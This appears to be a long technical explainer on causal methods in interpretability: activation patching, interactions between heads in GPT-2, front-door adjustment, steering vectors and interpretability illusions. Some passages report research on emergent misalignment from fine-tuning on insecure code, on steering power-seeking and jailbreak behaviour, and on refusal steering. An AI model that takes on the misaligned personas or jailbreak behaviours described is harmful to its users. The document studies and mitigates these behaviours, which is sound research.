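Benchmarks can hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from short programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component. A method that does well on these transformers may still do badly on a trained model.

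### Name movers and their backups

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification that Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small in 2022. *Duplicate token*, *previous token* and *induction* heads detect that a name has occurred twice. *S-inhibition* heads use this to direct attention away from the repeated name, and *name mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output. *Negative name movers* make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found *backup name movers* only by ablating all the name movers together.

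Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three new names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives each head's effect on the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, with the head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
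| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.361 (142) | −0.359 (141) | 0.002 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |

Noising makes the name movers look unimportant. The name mover L9H6 has the second-largest effect under denoising, but replacing its output in a clean run improves the answer. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

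Ranking heads by the pure effect, as denoising does, misses eight of the circuit's nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. Only L5H5 ranks in the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, whereas noising ranks all nine there. Restoring one of these heads in a run where no name repeats has no effect, because the heads it works with still have their corrupted values.

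Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition contribute less to the difference between them. Agreement between noising and denoising therefore doesn't show that a ranking is complete.

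No single patch can show that L11H2 helps when the three name movers are ablated. In the intact model it favours the wrong name, so it ranks near the bottom in both directions, and its interaction is almost zero. Ablating the name movers first changed its effect from −0.36 to 0.24 and raised L10H2's from 0.05 to 0.31. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that it made up for about 70% of what the ablated component had contributed. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

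A negative interaction isn't reliable evidence of a backup, even though it resembles the OR row of the earlier table. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so their interaction must be with something else. To learn which components depend on each other, a researcher has to patch them at the same time, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and even more groups of three.

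### What this means for claims about circuits

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then make a claim about the highest-scoring components as a set. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a whole set equals the sum of the separate noising estimates plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million of these interaction terms, and the individual scores include none of them.

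Interactions between components can be large. In the Greater-Than circuit, ablating the second MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891.

Ablating the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Dividing the first number by the second would suggest that the circuit is responsible for 129% of what the heads do. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. We can therefore only say whether those heads contribute to the task after specifying what the other 26 are doing.

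A claim about a circuit therefore needs to include the direction of the patch, the pair of prompts, and what the other components were doing. "Restoring these heads is enough to recover the answer" and "the model can't answer without these heads" are different claims that need different experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda add that neither experiment shows that a circuit is the *smallest* one that works, and they suggest testing a proposed circuit by noising everything outside it on a wide range of prompts.

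With *path patching*, a researcher can make a more specific claim by allowing a change in one component to reach only one later component while every other route keeps its old value. Unlike ordinary patching, this can distinguish a head that affects the output through a second head from one that affects it directly while the second head only adjusts the size of the effect. But the other routes must be set to either clean or corrupted values, so the measured effect still includes any interaction with them.

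The same gap between individual scores and joint effects affects steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use mediation to choose which attention heads to steer. They score each head separately by running a prompt such as "Instructions to plant a flower", replacing that head's activation with the one it has on "Instructions to plant a bomb", and measuring how much more likely the model becomes to write its original reply to the bomb prompt. They then steer the highest-scoring heads together.

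Difference-of-means steering towards refusal in a Qwen model succeeded 46% of the time with heads chosen this way, averaged over many strengths and numbers of heads, compared with 20% for heads chosen by probes and 25% for random heads. On the same task in an OLMo model, probes did slightly better (58% against 55%). Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the chosen heads together, so the success rates include any interactions between those heads. The ranking doesn't account for interactions, so it can miss heads that would steer well only in combination, as denoising missed the induction heads in GPT-2.

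## What can be done when the confounder cannot be measured?

Adjusting for topic requires topic labels, but some confounders have no labels, because nobody recorded them or nobody knows what they are. In papers about language models, the hidden confounder is often the training corpus, the text the model learned from. In *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022) drew the knowledge from training as an unobserved common cause of a household task and the steps the model plans for it. In *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, Yang, Huang and Wei (2023) drew the training images as a common cause of an image classifier's features and its predictions. But it isn't obvious that the corpus confounds anything in a finished model.

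### Is the training corpus a confounder?

A confounder has to vary. In the drug example, resistance could confound the comparison because some patients had it and others didn't. In a study of one finished model, every prompt goes through the same weights, which came from the same corpus. If we call that corpus z₀, then P(z₀) = 1 and the adjustment formula has only one term:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z) = P(y | x, z₀)

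Every record in the study comes from corpus z₀, so the right-hand side is the unadjusted estimate. Using a single corpus rules out confounding by corpus, but the topic of the prompt can still confound the study.

The training corpus is an ordinary confounder in a study that compares models trained on different corpora. Suppose a researcher trains 20 models on corpora with different shares of French and finds that models with a stronger "French" direction write more French. More French text could strengthen both that direction and whatever makes the models write French, so the direction itself might have no effect.

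In a training corpus, sentences about nurses contain "she" more often than sentences about engineers, because more nurses than engineers have been women, and a model will learn that pattern. Suppose it ends up with a neuron that fires on "nurse" and raises the probability of "she" from 50% to 90%. Being a nurse doesn't make anyone a woman, so the correlation in the corpus is spurious, but the neuron's effect on the model's output is causal. If a researcher silences the neuron, the probability falls back to 50%, so the neuron's effect is 40 percentage points. A researcher who adjusted this effect away because it came from the corpus would report that the neuron does nothing, and somebody checking the model for gender bias would miss the bias.

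If we don't like what a model learned, we have to change the model or its inputs, because changing the estimate only hides the problem.

### The language-confusion study

*Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reply in a language the user didn't ask for. Llama 2, for example, may start an answer in Japanese and switch to English halfway through. The researchers attribute this to training data that is mostly English. In their causal graph, the corpus is a common cause of the reply and of a "language vector", the part of the residual stream that determines the reply's language.

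Their method doesn't use the corpus. They train a probe to recognise a text's language from its activations, and keep the few percent of coordinates to which the probe gives the largest weights. They then run 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair contains a demonstration in the desired language and the other doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired prompts' activations in the selected coordinates, and they add it at every layer while the model writes.

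They call this average a treatment effect and write it as E[V(p, z)] − E[V(p*, z)], where p and p* are the two prompts and z is the corpus. The corpus is the same in both terms, so the formula measures the effect of the demonstration in one fixed model. Only one prompt in each matched pair has a demonstration, so the vector, which is a difference of means, may also include the model's general response to seeing a demonstration. Adding English demonstrations to the other prompts would have removed this difference.

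It works very well for steering. The table shows how often Llama 2 replied in the right language on 500 questions of each type in five languages.

| Method | Question in the target language | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46% | 20% |
| One demonstration in the prompt | 81% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning | 92% | 69% |
| Steering | 98% | 99% |

The fine-tuning used only 100 examples per language, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The choice of coordinates mattered. Steering a random 4% of them gave 56% on questions in the target language, and steering the 4% with the smallest probe weights gave 36%, which is worse than doing nothing. (In that comparison, the figures for the best coordinates are identical to those for Llama 3 elsewhere in the paper, but Llama 2's own 98% supports the same conclusion.)

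None of this tests whether the corpus causes language confusion. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine how the distribution of training data affects the language of the replies. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages.

### Front-door adjustment

Some hidden confounders do vary from case to case. In the earlier example of user ratings, irritation affected both the prompt and the rating, and nobody recorded it. Suppose the company wants to know whether rude prompts lead to low ratings because the model answers them curtly. The graph has the paths

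rude prompt → curt reply → low rating
rude prompt ← irritation → low rating

and these are invented records of 1,000 conversations.

| Prompt | Reply | Conversations | Low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | curt | 400 | 280 |
| Rude | full | 100 | 50 |
| Polite | curt | 100 | 50 |
| Polite | full | 400 | 120 |

Users who wrote rude prompts gave low ratings 66% of the time, compared with 34% for other users. Some of this 32-point difference comes from irritation. The company can't adjust for irritation, but it can separately estimate the effect along each of the two arrows in the causal path.

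The model replies curtly to 80% of rude prompts and 20% of polite ones. The user's irritation doesn't confound this comparison, because the prompt is the model's only input.

The effect of a curt reply on the rating does have a backdoor path, curt reply ← rude prompt ← irritation → low rating, but the prompt is on that path and the company has recorded it. Ordinary backdoor adjustment for the prompt gives

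- curt: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6
- full: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4

We then combine the two steps:

- rude: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- polite: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The effect of rudeness is 12 points, which is the 60-point difference in curtness multiplied by the 20-point effect of curtness. With X for the prompt, M for the reply and Y for the rating, the general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

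This is front-door adjustment, which Pearl introduced in 1995. The inner sum is the backdoor adjustment for the effect of M on Y, so x′ runs over all values of the treatment, regardless of x.

*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) lists three conditions that the mediator has to meet:

1. Every causal path from X to Y goes through M.
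2. No backdoor path between X and M is open.
3. X blocks every backdoor path between M and Y.

The formula also needs overlap, so each kind of reply must occur with each kind of prompt.

Even in this example, the conditions are easy to break, and the table of ratings would look the same if they were broken. If rude prompts also make the model less accurate, some of their effect on ratings does not go through curtness, and the formula leaves it out. Part of the other 20 points would then be a real effect rather than confounding. If irritated users also write shorter prompts, and short prompts get curt replies, condition 2 fails because irritation affects curtness through prompt length as well as rudeness. Difficult questions might cause both curt replies and low ratings, which would break condition 3.

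### Can a hidden layer be the mediator?

For a single attention head, the treatment is its activation and the hidden confounder is whatever earlier layers encode about the prompt. A single later component fails condition 1 as a mediator, because the head's output can bypass it through the residual stream. The whole residual stream at a later layer, at every position in the text, does intercept every path from the head to the output. But then condition 2 fails, because earlier layers also write to the stream without going through the head:

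head ← earlier layers → later residual stream

A researcher could instead make the whole prompt the treatment and the whole residual stream at some layer the mediator. In a frozen model, this graph meets all three front-door conditions, but it has no hidden confounder, so there is no reason to use the front-door formula. Patching already measures the effect directly. Overlap also fails, because the prompt determines the stream.

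Front-door adjustment therefore seems to have little use inside a single forward pass. The ratings example comes closer to meeting the method's conditions because the mediator is a sampled reply and the user's mood can affect the model only through the prompt.

### Sparse mediation steering

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, nevertheless base a steering method on front-door conditions. Their graph is X → H → Y, where X is the prompt, H the activation at one layer and Y the output. For a steering vector δ, their main theorem is

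P(Y | do(H = h + δ)) = Σₕ′ P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x) P(H = h′ | X = x)

Adjusting for the prompt to estimate the effect of an activation H on an outcome Y requires that H and Y have no unmeasured confounder, that the prompt blocks every backdoor path between them, and that every relevant activation has a positive probability given the prompt.

The first factor in the sum doesn't contain h′, and the probabilities of h′ add up to 1, so the right-hand side reduces to P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x), the output that the later layers produce from the steered activation. This is correct, but it only describes what steering does. H is the treatment, and no other variable acts as the mediator. The theorem also assumes there is no hidden confounder, so front-door adjustment isn't needed.

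The third condition also fails, because the early layers are deterministic and the activations therefore lack overlap. Doan and colleagues argue that the condition holds because the early layers are a smooth deterministic function. The failure doesn't matter in practice, since they calculate the effect by running the later layers on the steered activation, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

It builds on BiPO, which learns a steering vector from pairs of preferred and dispreferred replies. Adding the vector makes the preferred reply more likely, and subtracting it does the reverse. Doan and colleagues also learn a mask that selects which of the activation's 4,096 coordinates to change, and a penalty pushes the mask's entries towards zero. They trained masks with targets of 70%, 80% and 90% zeros. A language model rated the steered replies from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most of the behaviour.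 At the strongest positive setting, the ratings were as follows.

| Behaviour | Full vector | Masked vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86 to 2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73 to 3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The masked vectors steer almost as well as the full one. Doan and colleagues describe them as using 10% to 30% of the coordinates, but in their power-seeking measurements 66% to 68% of the coordinates were zero whatever the target, so about a third were used. For hallucination and jailbreaks, more than 40% were used.

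The claim that the mask finds the coordinates that *mediate* a behaviour has weaker support. The evidence is that after steering at layer 15, the 26.7% of coordinates selected by the mask held 94.3% of the change in activations at layer 16. But the residual stream carries whatever is added at layer 15 forward to layer 16, so much of the change would be in the selected coordinates whichever ones the mask had picked. The comparison with a random 26.7% of coordinates is also hard to interpret, because they held 51.2% of the change, where we would expect about 27%. A better test would train a steering vector on a random mask of the same size. If that vector steered equally well, the learned mask would be one of many that work.

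They also say that masking reduces off-target effects, but they don't report tests of unrelated abilities, where such effects would appear. The closest evidence is that masked vectors suppressed wealth-seeking better than the full vector, with scores of 1.12 to 1.14 compared with 1.40.

### Chains of thought as mediators

Other researchers apply front-door adjustment to a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, draw a hidden "internal bias" as a common cause of the user's query and the answer, with the chain of thought as the mediator. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a similar graph in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*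 (2026) continues this line of work with a shorter form of reasoning.

The arrow from bias to query is hard to justify, because a model's bias doesn't affect what the user types. Zhao et al. and Ren et al. also recognise that the query is fixed. With only one query q, the front-door formula becomes Σ_c P(c | q) P(a | c, q), where c is the chain of thought and a is the answer. This sum equals P(a | q), the unadjusted frequency of the answer.

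In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace entities in the background text that comes with the question, generate chains of thought for the altered versions, and use these to weight the answers. In their example, three of five chains led to "Jaret" and two to the correct answer, "Marie", which the weighting selected. They report better accuracy than existing prompting methods. This may work because it favours answers that hold up when the context changes, but it doesn't remove a hidden confounder.

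The chain of thought also fails condition 1, as Gui and Ji (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. The model still reads the original prompt when it writes the answer, so the prompt can affect the answer without going through the reasoning.

### Hiding the spurious cue

Gui and Ji want a model to stop relying on associations between events when it solves logic problems. On a set of deductive puzzles called PrOntoQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 83.5% correctly when the statements agreed with common sense, but 61.25% when the researchers had swapped the events so that they didn't. Their graph is

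events → prompt ← logic → answer

The prompt is a collider, and a language model always conditions on it, which can make the events correlate with the logic and therefore with the answer.

To address this, they have GPT-4o-mini replace the events in each problem with randomly chosen capital letters, so "The alarm is set" might become "Q = 1". They then fine-tune a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on the rewritten problems and rewrite the test problems the same way. The random letters can't carry information about the logic, so they work like the coin flip in a trial. The table shows accuracy on PrOntoQA and on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about causal inference, after fine-tuning on 100 examples with written-out reasoning.

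| Test set | Training problems | Agrees with common sense | Contradicts common sense | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | original | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| PrOntoQA | letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| CLadder | original | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder | letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |

On PrOntoQA, the letters raised accuracy by 12 points where common sense misleads and lowered it by 12 points where common sense helps. Gui and Ji write that the loss on common-sense problems is consistently within 3%. This table contradicts that, although the loss was only half a point when they trained on 90% of the data. Part of the loss probably comes from removing the shortcut, because a model that can see the events can sometimes answer from general knowledge without doing the logic.

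The associations that the model learned in pre-training may well still be in its weights. The procedure only keeps the events that trigger them out of the prompt, so the fine-tuned model might show the old behaviour again if it were given a problem in its original wording.

### Blocking the correlation during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to stop the model from learning the correlation in the first place. Their main example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and others reported in 2025. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The graph is

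task ← curator's intent → persona

The curator had asked for code with hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example taught both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (someone malicious). Betley and others tested the common cause directly by changing it. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the broad misalignment didn't appear.

Usually nobody knows in advance which unwanted property a dataset carries, so there is nothing to label. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead assume that a model learns a persona and a task in different ways. A persona is the same in every example, so learning it should change the weights in one consistent direction. A task such as coding has many parts, so learning it should spread the changes over many directions.

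Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction in the change to each weight matrix (its top singular vectors, u and v). It then discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting from each gradient g its component along that direction:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The model keeps what it learned along this direction before fine-tuning but can't easily add to it. Deleting the direction from the activations would also remove that earlier learning, which the task may require.

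Suppose the persona pushes the weights by 8 in one direction, and the task pushes them by 1 in each of 16 mutually perpendicular directions, for a total length of 4. The strongest direction in the sum will be close to the persona's. Even if it were one of the task's 16 directions, removing it would take away only one sixteenth of the task's squared length. But if the task were so uniform that it pushed by 9 in a single direction, GRASP would remove the task's push and leave the persona's.

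The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The misalignment figures come from 800 replies to general questions, excluding incoherent ones.

| Method | Uses labels | Misaligned replies | Insecure code on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Deleting a direction from activations during training | yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Blocking a labelled direction in the gradients | yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
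| GRASP | no | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The figure for ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1% without that exclusion, so most of the replies counted as misaligned were incoherent. GRASP scored 0.0% by both measures, but with 800 replies its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP lowered the share of misaligned replies from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 20 replies to 4. The model followed the style of the medical training data as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the direction from the activations after training lowered the misaligned share to 0.3%, but the model then followed that style about half as well and refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

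The third test used 3,407 real Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned to the political right and the rest were neutral. Fine-tuning on them raised the probability of a right-leaning reply on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial advice with GRASP, at 0.99 out of 5 against 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with GRASP still made the advice worse, though by less. They suggest that the ordinarily fine-tuned model had picked up Reddit's casual style. If so, the direction that GRASP blocked may have represented casual style as well as politics, and the method has no labels to separate the two.

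## How can one test whether an intervention acts through the intended concept?

The direction that GRASP blocked in the Reddit experiment may have represented politics, casual style or both, and the method had no labels to tell them apart. It is similarly uncertain what a steering vector represents, because its name comes from the examples used to build it. But one can test a finished vector by checking whether the model behaves as it should if the edit changed only the named concept.

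Crediting an intervention's effect to a concept assumes consistency, which here means that making the model more polite has the same effect however it is done. Asking for a polite reply and adding a vector in layer 15 may both produce polite text, but the vector may also make replies longer or favour certain words. It may also push the activations to values that no prompt would produce, and the later layers were not trained to handle such values. The edit is still well defined, but its effect may not be due to politeness.

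### A patch that creates the variable it seems to find

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output. To find a concept *within* an activation, researchers patch along a single direction v, of length 1, and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the two activations' positions along v. If the output changes to A's answer, it's tempting to conclude that the model stores the difference between A and B along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why this can be wrong.

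Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later components read it and would produce A's answer if it were 1. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Patching from A into B along either direction alone does not change the model's answer. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model gives A's answer. The patch changes the second coordinate only because the prompts differ in the first, which the model ignores.

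Replacing the whole activation exposes the illusion. B's activation becomes (1, 0), and the output stays as it was.

Misleading directions of this kind are likely in the hidden neurons of an MLP, which usually outnumber its output dimensions several times over, so many directions there have no effect on anything later. Some search methods, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), make them more likely. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts, and this objective rewards a misleading direction as much as one that encodes a genuine variable. In the "Mary and John" task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that does encode the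 position, and confirmed its role with further experiments.

Other researchers had found that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact the model recalls even if the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues' result may explain why. They show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such a change, so the edit could also work through a dormant pathway.

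Wu and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, if A's activation is (1, 1) and B's is (−1, −1), the model stores the difference along the diagonal, even if later layers ignore the first coordinate. An ignored component in v therefore doesn't prove an illusion. Patching the whole activation distinguishes the two cases, because it changes the answer in this example but wouldn't in an illusion.

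Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows that advice and also chooses its subspaces by how independently they vary, without using the effect of patching. In the first example, an activation's position along the diagonal exactly determines its position along the perpendicular direction, so such a method would reject the diagonal.

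### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (0, 1) is also far from anything the model produces on A or B. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce such activations. Suppose the activations for one class of prompts fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from an activation at (1, 0) and the second from one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper proves that, with enough patches, some patched activations fall outside every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

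They then measured it for three common methods: patching along a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another. These are fairly mild edits. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Grant and colleagues accept that such results can still be valid. The divergence doesn't undermine claims about the output if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation has diverged, or use only the sign of a coordinate whose size has changed. It can still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, which may respond to the change before a later layer discards it. They call the divergence pernicious when the unusual activation switches on a pathway that is normally inactive. The model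 may then produce the expected answer through a different mechanism, or behave differently on inputs that the experiment didn't include.

A training penalty that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones is a partial remedy. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this penalty reduced the divergence caused by DAS without lowering its accuracy. But an edit can stay close to natural activations and still act through the wrong concept.

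### Parasite features

The model may use the direction that distinguishes the prompts, and the direction that changes the output need not be dormant. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender and another for number. The gender coordinate is −1 for "The man next to the counter" and 1 for "The woman next to the counter". The number coordinate is −1 for both because both subjects are singular. The model writes "are" instead of "is" when the number coordinate is above 0.

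The usual form of DAS only rotates the activation, so it reads and writes along the same direction. Patching from the woman prompt into the man prompt can then raise number by at most 1, to 0, which isn't quite enough to change the verb. If the search can also stretch and skew the space, it can read along gender, (1, 0), and write along (1, 2). The two prompts differ by 2 in gender, so the man's activation becomes (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3), and the model writes "are". Patching the other way gives (−1, −5), and the verb stays "is", as the rule requires. These swaps make it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

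Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates the groups of prompts, another steers the output, and the prompts in each group are close enough together along the first direction. In a Pythia language model with 1 billion parameters, they found a map that made gender control verb number. A plain rotation had a weaker effect.

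Unlike that rule, the hypothesis in the second case had seemed plausible. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry and adding 18 and 11 does not, so if the model uses such a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation couldn't find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could.

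To find out what the map had done, they moved activations to points all over the plane formed by those two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. For a genuine feature, the subject's number controlling the verb, the ordinary activations for singular prompts already lay where the model writes singular verbs, and those for plural prompts lay where it writes plural ones. For the carry, the two groups of sums lay side by side in a region where moving the activation did not change the output. The output changed only when the activation moved at right angles to the line between the two groups.

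Deleting the plane from the residual stream reduced accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model barely needs the plane for addition, although other components may have compensated for the loss.

A parasite feature can produce activations that are common in the model, since other prompts may naturally activate the steering direction. Checking for divergence from the model's usual activations would then miss it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering has the same weakness, because the direction a probe finds for one concept may happen to push the output towards something unrelated.

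### Random directions and shuffled labels

Adding any large enough vector may disturb a model, so the simplest control is to add a random vector of the same length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control to test a vector for switching between English and Chinese. The vector was the principal component that best separated the two languages in activations on 20,000 translated sentence pairs. With the vector added in layer 18 of a small Qwen model, 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. In steering from Chinese to English, the language vector cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors cut it only to 86.6%.

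The random-vector control rules out the explanation that any vector of that size would switch the language. It mattered more in a small Llama model, where random vectors in the late layers caused some drift between languages.

A random vector is a weak control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any particular direction is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so adding it barely changes activations along the directions the model uses. A vector for a different concept, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control. Neither control can show that a vector is free of confounders, because an equal mix of politeness and formality will also outperform a random vector.

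Another control is to shuffle the examples' labels at random and recompute the difference of means. Shuffling makes every property equally common in the two groups on average, so the vector should shrink towards zero. If the new vector still steers as well as the original, the labels weren't responsible for the effect. But shuffling removes the group differences in both the concept and the confounder, so it doesn't show which of them made the original vector work.

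Yuan and Vlachos report that a shuffled vector still "repaired" 100% of the contradiction items, while random noise vectors and vectors at right angles to theirs did nothing. They explain that success and answer were so closely linked that the shuffled vector still pointed along the difference between the two answers. But a random shuffle should cancel most of that difference. The likelier reason is that they rescale every vector to the same length before adding it, which would amplify a small chance imbalance between the groups to full strength. Another shuffle could have produced a vector pointing the opposite way. It would be better to run many shuffles and report each vector's length before rescaling.

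### Comparison with the model's own activations

If steering puts the model in the state it would have while doing the task normally, copying in that normal state should work as well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this, starting with a case where an edit does change the model's state.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves through a small system and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the model uses that representation as its record, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one of the two systems tested and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random subspaces. When the researchers also changed the next move, the model applied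 the new move to the altered state, so the edit had supplied a state rather than just an answer.

They then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. The scrambled version paired the translations with the wrong words, and they tested whether steering could restore the right answer. The scale below measures how much steering raises the right answer's log-probability relative to its rival's, where 1 is the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

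| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add a random vector of equal length | 0.175 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Add other meaningful vectors of equal length | 0.612 to 0.665 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |

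In Qwen, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical distance between the activations on the scrambled and correct prompts, and in Llama it was 26 times as long. The vector therefore doesn't work by restoring the activation the model normally has at that layer.

The test can't show what the vector does instead. The correct activation had almost no effect either, so the model probably keeps much of the information at earlier positions in the text or assembles it in later layers. The experiment covers one task for each model, with 64 prompts, and the researchers chose both tasks because steering worked well on them.

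The Qwen results also show that a random vector isn't a sufficient control. The function vector easily beat the random one, but three other meaningful vectors did slightly better than the function vector. Two of these came from the same task, so their success isn't surprising, while the third came from a different task. In Llama, only the right vector worked.

A further test kept the task the same but changed which words stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new rule, but part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old word. If the vector had improved the model's understanding of the task, its effect should have followed the new rule too.

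### Transfer to tasks the model already solves

Yuan and Vlachos designed the cross-rule transfer test to catch vectors that push the model towards a particular answer. The researcher applies the vector, without any gate, to related rules on which the model is already at least 95% accurate, and counts how many correct answers become wrong. The vector is considered a general repair if accuracy stays above 95%, and a label override if accuracy falls sharply and most of the new errors are the answer it was meant to encourage.

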